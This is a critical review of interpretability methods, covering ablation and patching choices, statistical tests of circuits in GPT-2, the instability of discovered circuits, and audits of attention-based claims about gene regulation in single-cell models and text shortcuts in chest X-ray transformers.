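Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs. Activation patching substitutes the component's output from a run on a different input. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's output, then inserts that output while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the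 component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

The choice of replacement value can determine the result. Suppose a head outputs about 10 on every input, and later layers have adapted to that value. The output carries no information about the input, but changing it to 0 could disrupt everything downstream. Mean ablation would keep it at about 10 and change almost nothing. The same head would be bright on a heatmap made with zero ablation and dark on one made with mean ablation. Mean ablation can also introduce unnatural values. If a head outputs −5 for singular subjects and 5 for plural ones, its mean of 0 may be a value that later layers have never received.

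In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a method that prunes a network's connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. With the same GPT-2 task and threshold, the method kept 353 connections on average when they patched in activations from an altered prompt, and 2,195 when they patched in zeros.

### The same number of random heads

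Removing 25 heads from a small language model will probably do some damage whichever 25 a researcher picks. The question is whether the highlighted heads do more damage than others. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to focus their attention on the same inputs, then removed each group and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same size. Xu calls this a closure test. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so a positive change is damage:

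| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Random sets, mean ± standard deviation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 |
| OLMoE, natural text in one group of inputs | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 |

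The second row shows why a large drop in performance proves little by itself. The loss rose by 2.69, but the same test on random heads from the same layers raised it by more than half that amount.

The $z$ of 36 is less impressive than it looks, because it was inflated by five random sets that happened to have almost identical effects. The damage itself was smaller than in the first row. Ranking the candidate against only five random sets can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. Under Xu's general protocol, the random heads could also come from any layer, while the natural-text candidates in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B were all in the first few layers, where heads may matter more. In the first row, even the intact model predicted the right token only 1 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of how a model performs that task.

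OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. Xu first grouped its heads using natural text and found nothing. Xu then sorted the inputs by the route they took through the model, and in one group of inputs the clusters matched known types of head. The match was 3.05 standard deviations better than the average for random sortings of the inputs, and none of ten random sortings equalled it. Although the pattern passed this sensible null test, the resulting set of 22 heads did not help the model's predictions. Removing them *improved* the predictions, and did so even more on inputs outside the group.

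Pythia's result on natural text depends on the measure. The loss hardly moved, but accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, and the raw score (logit) of the correct token fell by 3.00. Xu recommends judging by accuracy and the logit, and suggests that later parts of the network compensated for the missing heads. But the drop in accuracy is better evidence of damage than the drop in the logit, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and lowering all of them by 3.00 would leave the predictions unchanged.

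### Three strict tests of a circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested circuits that other researchers had published. They treated a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the input from edges outside the circuit with zeros or with activations from an altered prompt. For "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the altered prompt might have 1901 in place of 1973, so the answer no longer has to be above 73.

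An ideal circuit would do the task as well as the whole model and contain no unnecessary components, and the rest of the model would be unable to do the task without it. Shi and colleagues turn each requirement into a null hypothesis, so a circuit passes when the test *fails* to reject that hypothesis.

The equivalence test compares the scores of the circuit and the model on each prompt. If they are equally good, each should win about half of the time:

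$$H_0:\ \left|P(\text{circuit scores higher than model})-\tfrac12\right|<0.1$$

The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the rest has no information about the task, its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence with a statistic that also detects curved relationships, then shuffle the model's scores among the prompts to get a p-value. The minimality test checks the circuit for unnecessary edges.

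They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The others came from trained models, and the two largest were in GPT-2 small:

| Circuit's task | Edges | Circuit beats model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence (compiled) | 11 | Identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Count the share of x's (compiled) | 5 | Identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
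| Continue a repeated sequence (induction) | 6 | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Name the next argument in Python documentation (docstring) | 24 | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Choose a later year (greater-than) | 235 | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Name the person who receives something (indirect object) | 963 | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper contradicts itself on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main text counts it as minimal, but the appendix says that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the reference edges and that only the induction and compiled circuits passed.

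The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so failing it doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit performs very differently. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored much higher on half the prompts and much lower on the rest would pass.

A circuit may also pass because the test has too little statistical power. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but its dataset had only 40 sequences. Its measured dependence rounded to 0.001, the same as for the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which failed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real departure from the null hypothesis.

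### Finding the spurious edges

Removing an edge nearly always changes the score a little, so the minimality test needs to know how much the score changes when an edge is useless. Shi and colleagues get this reference by adding edges that probably have no role:

1. Remove one edge $e$ from the circuit $C$ and record the average absolute change in the task score, $\delta(e,C)$.
2. Return to the full circuit and add a random path from input to output that contains at least one new edge.
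3. Remove one of the new edges at random and record the change in the enlarged circuit's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random paths, 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others.
5. Count how many of these reference changes are smaller than $\delta(e,C)$.

The null hypothesis is that the edge is needed, which they define as having a larger effect than more than 90 percent of the added edges:

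$$H_0:\ P\big(\delta(e,C)>\delta(e_{\text{added}},C_{\text{enlarged}})\big)>0.9$$

An edge counts as unnecessary if its effect beats too few of the reference effects for the null hypothesis to be plausible. In the indirect-object circuit, a Bonferroni correction for 963 edges lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00005. Under the binomial distribution, this puts the cut-off at about 8,880 of the 10,000 reference effects, compared with about 8,950 without the correction. The correction therefore slightly favours the circuit by making unnecessary edges harder to detect.

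The reference is reliable only if the added paths do nothing. If some of them affect the task, the reference effects are too large and useful edges fail the test. The docstring circuit had the opposite problem, because its reference effects were almost all zero and even a tiny effect could look necessary. Shi and colleagues could still remove a few edges from the circuit without making it less faithful.

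They also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit stayed just as faithful after losing about 50 percent of its edges, and the indirect-object circuit after losing about 20 percent. So roughly 115 edges in the greater-than circuit and 190 in the indirect-object circuit were not needed to maintain faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the indirect-object circuit, its faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, probably because some heads push the model away from the right answer.

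### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

No circuit from a trained model passed all three strict tests, but a circuit can fail them and still be far better than chance. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones, built by adding random paths until they reached a given size. The sufficiency test checks whether the published circuit is closer to the full model than at least 90 percent of such random circuits. To pass at the 0.05 level, it must be closer than at least 96 of the 100.

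The greater-than and indirect-object circuits beat random circuits containing 90 percent of the whole model's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30 percent. As a random circuit grows, it becomes more likely to contain the published one. If only the published circuit can do the task, a random circuit should perform as well only when it contains the published one. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit.

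The partial-necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuit's edges came from outside the tested circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger. Oddly, for the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit when they took replacement activations from the altered prompt, but not when they used zeros. They suspect artefacts of the dataset. A plausible reason is that when every activation comes from the altered prompt, the model gives its normal answer to that prompt. Removing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which may push the output further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that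 the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### A causal map that did not predict where to edit

Causal tracing produces a heatmap from interventions instead of attention weights. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence until the model forgets the fact, then restores the original activations at one position and layer:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{noise, activations restored})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{noise})$$

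*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a heatmap for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. A cell is bright if restoring the activations there recovers the answer. Each cell here restores ten neighbouring layers at once, so even if only one layer mattered, a band of about ten cells would be bright.

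Other researchers had used such maps to choose which layer to edit to change a fact in a model. Hase and colleagues tested whether the maps predicted how well the edits worked. For 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well editing that layer's weights made the model give a chosen false answer. If the maps showed where to edit, larger tracing effects should go with more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

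Edits succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7 percent probably reflects the failures there, and the other layers left little variation for tracing to explain. But this near-universal success also counts against the maps, because editing worked just as well in layers they did not highlight. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, models and datasets.

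They then made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and using the correct answer as the target. This time the tracing effect was related to editing success, although the choice of layer still predicted success much better. The map may well show correctly where restored activations bring back a fact, but that doesn't establish where a researcher can overwrite it.

### A direction that the model does not use

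Makelov and colleagues found that patching can create the effect it seems to reveal. Suppose a component's output has two coordinates. The first depends on the prompt but has no effect on later parts of the network. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the answer. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0).

A researcher now patches from A into B along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The two outputs have projections $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ on it, so the patched output is

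$$(-1,0)+\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer changes. Patching the whole output would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. The diagonal seems to carry the difference between the prompts only because the patch uses a coordinate that has no effect on the answer to switch on one that is normally inactive.

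They found this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, whose sentences each name two people, a giver and a receiver. They searched the neurons of one layer for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching along this direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the figure fell to 13.5 percent. Patching all of the layer's neurons strengthened the preference by 8 percent. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

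Patching can also find directions that the model does use. Makelov and colleagues used the same method to find a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, and patching it reversed the model's preference on average. The effect was similar when they left out the unread part of the direction and when they patched the whole stream. Comparing these three interventions is an easy way to check whether the model uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because all information passing that point in the model must go through it.

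The illusion could explain what Hase and colleagues saw. Makelov and colleagues prove that for any patch along a single direction, some small edit to the layer's weights produces the same output at that position. An edit can therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### When either pathway is enough

Suppose a model gives the right answer if pathway A *or* pathway B works:

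| Working pathways | Right answer? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

If components A and B can each do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing. A heatmap of ablation effects would show no effect for either, although together they are responsible for the whole behaviour. Both would count as unnecessary under the minimality test, and a researcher who then deleted both would destroy the circuit. This is why Shi and colleagues had to check what happened as they removed edges one after another.

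Patching in the other direction reveals the pathways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes putting corrupted activations into a normal run, which tests whether a component is necessary, from restoring normal activations in a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient. If both pathways start out broken, restoring either one brings back the answer, so both are bright on the map. If the answer needed both A and B, removing either would break it, and restoring only one would not repair it.

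Sometimes the second pathway is mostly inactive until the first one fails. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers found such backup heads in GPT-2. An activation map would miss them too, since it shows only the undamaged model.

In Chen and colleagues' example, removing any one of three edges from the full model left accuracy on the indirect-object task at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. Guessing between the two names would give 50 percent, so the damaged model usually gave the wrong name a higher score. Testing edges one at a time would have missed this effect. A simple backup can't fully explain it, because the edges lie on a single route, from the input through the first block of neurons and a late head to the output, and cutting one edge should already have blocked that route.

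Testing combinations soon takes a lot of computation. BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the indirect-object circuit's 963 edges form more than 460,000. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) first narrowed the search to sets of five heads, then tested all 31 possible combinations within each set.

Quirke also shows that proving a component necessary does not establish what information it carries. In the language model Qwen, removing five heads damaged clock-time arithmetic much more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. This head probably carries something about the prompt in general rather than the requested operation. When Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209,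 but it rose by 1.338 in a control with the same operation in both prompts. Quirke's positive controls recovered transferable states only in other settings, so a component the study did not test might still carry such a state.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

Researchers usually publish one circuit, found with one dataset and one set of choices. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how different the circuit might have been with other data or choices. For each input, they measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when effects were estimated with a popular, fast gradient-based approximation.

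They then repeated the whole search on datasets resampled from the original and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Changing the settings could make the circuits differ more. In one Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the greater-than task, which shared only three edges, for an index of 0.086. Even if the large circuit had contained every edge of the small one, the index would have been only 0.36.

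Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index over at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8. They also distinguish two reasons for instability. The search may be noisy, which more data or a better method could fix. Alternatively, several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, in which case no amount of data would narrow them down to one.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of the noise is avoidable. To score an edge, the standard method moves from the altered prompt to the original in small steps, then multiplies the average gradient across those steps by the edge's total change in activation. Suppose the activation rises by 9 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the next, where the gradient is 5. The standard score is 10 × 3 = 30. Weighting each gradient by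 the change in its own step gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14, which is how much the output would change if the gradient stayed constant within each step. On resampled data, circuits found with the weighted score overlapped with each other about as much as those found with the standard score, or more.

They also consider some apparent failures harmless. A common measure of unfaithfulness is $|1-\text{circuit effect}/\text{model effect}|$. If the model's effect on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, the unfaithfulness is 2, although the effects differ by only 0.02. If the model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, the unfaithfulness is 0.25, although the difference is ten times as large.

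The two groups' results on rewording are harder to reconcile. Méloux and colleagues report an average index of 0.799 after paraphrasing, which suggests that wording matters less than resampling, although they did not paraphrase one of the three tasks. Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. They compared circuits for single sentences, which exposes differences that an average over a dataset can hide. They doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings.

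### One mechanism or many

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that a task has no unique circuit. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the indirect-object task when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero, and penalised overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both reached 100 percent accuracy but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1 percent. Across 20 circuits, 11 edges were common to all of them with the penalty and 20 without it.

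This is good evidence that the search has many solutions, but weaker evidence that the model uses them all. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 percent, although nearly all of the second circuit was still in place. Either the 96 edges that the two circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

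The shrinking intersection doesn't rule out a common core either. If each of 20 searches independently had a 90 percent chance of finding a given edge, all 20 would find it only 12 percent of the time. Twenty random circuits of this size would share no edges. The 11 shared edges did the task with over 90 percent accuracy by themselves. Chen and colleagues reply that no single edge is indispensable, and that they could still find working circuits without the three most important edges if they searched one sentence template at a time.

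Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits that look different, but conclude that they share one mechanism. They used a copying task in five Pythia models and varied only how common the words were, which gave 75 circuits. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. They call the misleading differences phantom specialization. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and their method detected the difference.

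In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their edges, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 percent in late layers, so two competent researchers could publish contradictory accounts of the same model.

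The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and a ten-edge circuit can overlap by at most 1 percent with a 1,000-edge circuit. With size held fixed, two discovered circuits led to different descriptions 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for random circuits. The discovered circuits are therefore informative, but not enough to determine where the behaviour happens.

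Much of the disagreement probably comes from which circuits each study included. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and tuned it to give small, accurate circuits. Mahale varied the search method, the ablation and the measure of success, and more than half of the surviving circuits had qualified under a measure so lenient that it rejected almost none. Circuits that all work well may share a mechanism even if the full range of published settings also produces many that don't. Both conclusions also rest on narrow evidence, since Mahale studied one task in one model and Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly studied a simple copying task.

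The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences altogether. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

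## Two audits: gene networks and chest X-rays

Some biologists try to infer which genes regulate which others from attention maps. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this practice in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, using 37 analyses of two transformers, scGPT and Geneformer.

### Reading a gene network from attention

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active thousands of genes are in one cell. The models scGPT and Geneformer treat the cell as a text and its genes as words, and they learn by filling in hidden genes. Their attention maps have genes on both axes, so a large weight between two genes looks like evidence that one regulates the other. Researchers average many maps to get a single network. *scPRINT*, a 2025 paper about another single-cell model, averages Geneformer's attention over all heads in each cell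 and then over cells. A 2026 survey, *Foundation models in omics research*, suggests that Geneformer's attention patterns "implicitly reconstruct regulatory networks".

The maps resemble known biology. Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's attention with TRRUST, a database of known regulators and their targets, and scored the match by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true pair (one listed in TRRUST) scores higher than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two true pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other pairs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Geneformer's best layer reached 0.750.

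When true pairs are rare, a ranking can have an AUROC of 0.75 and still have no true pairs at the top. Only 175 of about two million gene pairs were in TRRUST, and none of them were among the 1,000 pairs with the most attention in any layer examined.

The resemblance could also come from co-expression, the tendency of genes under common control to rise and fall together. Hacohen, Bingham and colleagues, in *Genes Are Not Words*, found that single-cell models fill in hidden genes from locally correlated partners. Attention could therefore follow co-expression without showing which gene regulates which.

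### A ranking that ignores the silenced gene

Experiments that silence one gene at a time allow a stricter test. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that attention links most strongly to the silenced gene should be the ones whose activity changes. Kendiukhov used published experiments on K562, a line of leukaemia cells, and took attention from layer 13, which had been chosen beforehand on brain tissue.

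| How the other genes are ranked | Silenced genes tested | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to or from the silenced gene | 280 | 0.704 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 280 | 0.703 |
| Dropout rate (how often sequencing detects no activity) | 151 | 0.81 |
| Mean activity | 151 | 0.84 |
| Variance of activity | 151 | 0.88 |

The score of 0.704 is less impressive than it looks alone, because the last three rankings predict the changes better without any information about which genes regulate which. Those rankings stay the same whichever gene the experimenters silence. They probably do well because a gene whose activity already varies a lot will respond to almost any disturbance.

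The rows use different numbers of silenced genes, so the comparison is slightly uneven. In a supplementary analysis of 269 silenced genes, variance still scores higher than the best attention layer, at 0.887 compared with 0.787.

To test whether attention, though the weaker predictor, adds information that the three gene-level measures lack, Kendiukhov trained a simple classifier on those measures and then added attention as a fourth input. The AUROC was 0.895 without attention, and adding it changed that by −0.0004, with a 95 percent interval from −0.001 to 0. The paper puts the power to detect a gain of 0.005 above 99 percent, based on 559,720 gene pairs. That count overstates the amount of independent evidence, since the pairs come from only 280 silenced genes and the same 2,000 or so genes recur each time. The interval is more convincing because it comes from resampling whole silenced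 genes.

Another check matched each responding gene to up to five non-responding genes with similar mean, variance and dropout. Attention still scored 0.609, which is better than chance, but again it added nothing to the gene-level measures. Perhaps the matched genes still differed slightly, and attention reflected those differences.

In retinal cells, the conclusion about attention depends on the baseline. Attention scored 0.747 and correlation 0.658, so a researcher who compared only these two would have reported a discovery. But variance scored 0.866. The three gene-level measures together scored 0.942, and adding attention raised this by 0.0001, a negligible gain even though its interval excludes zero.

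### An ablation with a blind spot

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they recovered TRRUST pairs, then removed the best ones. The score stayed at 0.704 without the top 5 or 10 heads, and fell to 0.703 without the top 20 and 0.701 without the top 50. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, with a p-value below $10^{-8}$. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

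The random comparison is weaker than this p-value suggests. Removing 50 random heads lowered the score by 0.0002. The p-value uses silenced genes as the sample, so it shows that one set of 20 heads affected the score, but it is little evidence about random sets in general.

A bigger problem is that the score is computed from the attention map itself, not from Geneformer's predictions. The paper doesn't state which layer supplied the map in these runs, but the starting score of 0.704 equals layer 13's. Removing every head in layer 14 didn't change the score at all, and neither did removing the neuron blocks of layers 13 to 15. This would happen if the map came from layer 13, because Geneformer computes that layer's attention before it reaches any of those parts. TRRUST recovery peaks in layer 15, so many of the "regulatory" heads are probably also too late in the network to affect the score.

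One of the paper's own controls fits this reading. Replacing the attention of TRRUST-ranked heads with equal weights changed Geneformer's final output 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. Kendiukhov correctly cites this as evidence that the interventions disturbed the network, but it also suggests that these heads contribute something to the model's output that the score cannot detect.

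### What survived

The count of 153 statistical tests includes 58 descriptive entries without p-values. Kendiukhov applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the other 95, and 63 remained significant. The correction hardly affects the central finding, which is that there is no effect, because it makes effects harder to declare. It did weaken the evidence for one of the paper's own proposals, a method that scores gene pairs separately within groups of similar cells. The method's improvement on real blood cells had a p-value of 0.03 before the correction and 0.053 after.

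Two trends in the attention maps did survive correction. Agreement with a database of interacting proteins was highest in the first layer, at 0.640, and agreement with TRRUST tended to increase with depth. The paper describes the protein trend as a steady decline, but agreement fell to 0.517 in the second layer and was back up to 0.574 in layer 13. The 37 analyses don't include a comparison with an untrained copy of Geneformer, so they can't show how much of these trends comes from training.

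The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. After Kendiukhov controlled for co-expression, or how similarly two genes behave, 97 percent of attention's association with TRRUST remained, so co-expression alone can't explain it. A different control, for what the genes' own activity statistics could predict, removed about 76 percent of the signal. In the supplement, Kendiukhov accordingly restates the claim, writing that attention reflects some regulation but is redundant with gene-level measures for predicting the effects of silencing a gene.

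The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, describes the layer pattern as exploratory, and its narrower subtitle mentions only this prediction task. It also reports that the procedure detects regulatory signal planted in the data, which fills a gap acknowledged in the preprint. The conclusion applies mainly to Geneformer, because the main comparisons with silencing experiments used Geneformer's attention, not scGPT's.

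*Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) makes a more optimistic claim about a different model, which learns directly from gene-silencing experiments. Its attention maps recovered the network around the gene GFI1B, with a 6.6-fold enrichment. Both results could be right, since a model trained on the effects of silencing may learn regulation that is hard to infer from undisturbed cells. But highly variable genes could be overrepresented both among the genes a model attends to and among those known to respond to silencing, so an enrichment figure needs the same comparison with variance.

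### A head that attends to the corner

Chest X-rays often have text in a corner, such as a hospital's label or a patient number, and classifiers can learn to use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for an attention head that responds to this text. Such a head would be spurious in the second sense, a real component that responds to a misleading cue.

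They searched the 144 heads of ViT-Base, an image transformer trained on ordinary photographs. On the first X-ray they examined, head L8H10 gave 0.346 of its attention to a single patch, which contained the letters "D CLINO" in the top-left corner. No other head gave more than 0.124 to any one patch.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then took 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and, for each one, divided the head's average attention per patch in the top-left corner by its average in the centre, where the lungs are. They called an image spurious if this ratio was above 2, and 123 images (62 percent) were. In those images, the nine corner patches together received about 15 percent of the head's attention, an average of 0.0164 each. That is three times an even share, but less than half of the 34.6 percent on the first X-ray. The paper later describes the 34.6 percent figure as if it applied to all 123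 images.

### What the cut-off decides

Muhumuza and Kalenzi split the images into two groups by this ratio, so the groups had to differ on it. They report p < 0.0001 for the difference between the groups, whose mean ratios were 57.5 and 0.77. Even ten random numbers, split into the top five and the bottom five, give a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008, on a rank test.

The ratio also exaggerates the contrast because it becomes very large when attention to the lungs is close to zero. The mean ratios differ by a factor of 75, but the corner patches in the "spurious" images received only about six times as much attention as those in the other images.

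Muhumuza and Kalenzi write that any cut-off between 2 and 10 would produce the same groups. That would be good evidence for two distinct kinds of image, but they don't give the counts at other cut-offs. They instead cite the lack of overlap between the groups, which the cut-off guarantees.

A test on 200 X-rays from a second collection provides better evidence. The same head exceeded the cut-off in 158 of them, and the researchers had chosen that head using other data, so their choice could not have biased the result. They also report rates of 88 and 80 percent in two other image transformers, but they searched for a new head in each of those networks and measured it on the original 200 X-rays.

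They then edited the images. Covering the corner with a flat grey square increased attention to it further, apparently because the square contrasted with its surroundings. So they used software to fill the corner with realistic tissue texture instead. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the "spurious" group and hardly changed in the other group.

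This shows that something in the corner attracts the head's attention. It doesn't show that the head responds to text specifically, because filling in the corner removes the contrast along with the letters, and the grey square suggests that contrast is enough. The difference between the groups also partly results from how the images were grouped. Images with little attention on the lungs were more likely to count as spurious, so almost any change to them might have raised that attention. Filling in a different corner of the same images would have been a useful control.

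### Whether the mark affects the diagnosis

Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed L8H10 from two versions of ViT-Base that other people had trained on chest X-rays, because ViT-Base itself doesn't make diagnoses. In the first version, the diagnosis changed in 4.9 percent of the "spurious" images and 5.2 percent of the others (p = 0.340). In the second, it changed in one of the 200 images. If the head carried a shortcut based on corner marks, removing it should have changed the diagnosis more often in the images where it attended to the corner.

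The test is too small to rule out a modest effect. With six changed diagnoses in one group and four in the other, the true difference could be roughly six percentage points in either direction. The paper also doesn't report what happens when a random head is removed, or whether the changed diagnoses became more or less accurate.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, so the network can work without this one. To test this, they removed two more heads along with it. About 10 percent of diagnoses changed, again with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.532), and they took this as proof that the signal is spread across still more components. But they had picked the two extra heads because the heads' attention was concentrated, and they report no corner ratio for either. These heads may have nothing to do with the corner, so removing them can't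 show that other heads also carry the corner signal.

A simpler explanation is that L8H10 contributes little to the diagnosis. The study measured attention weights but not value vectors, so even the bright corner patch may add almost nothing to the head's output. The paper reports only how filling in the marks on the X-rays affected attention, but Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had the edited X-rays and two classifiers they needed to test whether it also changed the diagnoses. If it didn't, there would be little reason to suspect a shortcut in any head. A change would show that the shortcut was real and give a starting point for finding the components responsible.

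### Fine-tuning on 200 images

Muhumuza and Kalenzi also tested whether further training on X-rays would suppress the head's behaviour. They used 200 images and two training schemes:

| Training | Images with ratio above 2 | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 35.6 |
| Last two layers only | 61.0% | 34.8 |
| All 12 layers | 62.5% | 29.2 |

They read the last row as a sign that training may strengthen the shortcut. The increase is two images out of 200, while the mean ratio fell by 18 percent.

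The middle row suggests that a change of one or two images means little. L8H10 is in layer 8, and its attention depends only on the layers up to that point, so training the last two layers of a 12-layer network can't affect it. The count still changed by one image, so the difference must have come from something else in the procedure.

The head still attended to corners after full training, with 121 of the 123 "spurious" images remaining above the cut-off. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that training preserves this behaviour because the marks help to predict disease, but they don't measure whether the marks and diagnoses were related in their images. Training could also have left the behaviour unchanged because the head hardly affected the diagnosis. They acknowledge that 200 images is a small sample and propose comparing training on marked X-rays with training on the same number of unmarked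 ones.

### The deciding step in each audit

For the gene networks, the comparison with variance changed the verdict. Variance uses no information about the silenced gene, and comparing against it showed that the map wasn't needed for the prediction. Stricter corrections would not have changed the verdict, because an average AUROC of 0.70 over 280 silenced genes is much too high to be chance. A comparison with an untrained Geneformer might not have changed it either, since the trained model has evidently learned something about genes.

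For the X-rays, the earlier results supported the claim that attention head L8H10 often favours a high-contrast corner, and that claim still stands. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then removed the head and looked at the diagnoses. This was the only test that could have supported the claim that the classifiers use the head to read hospital marks, and the claim failed it.
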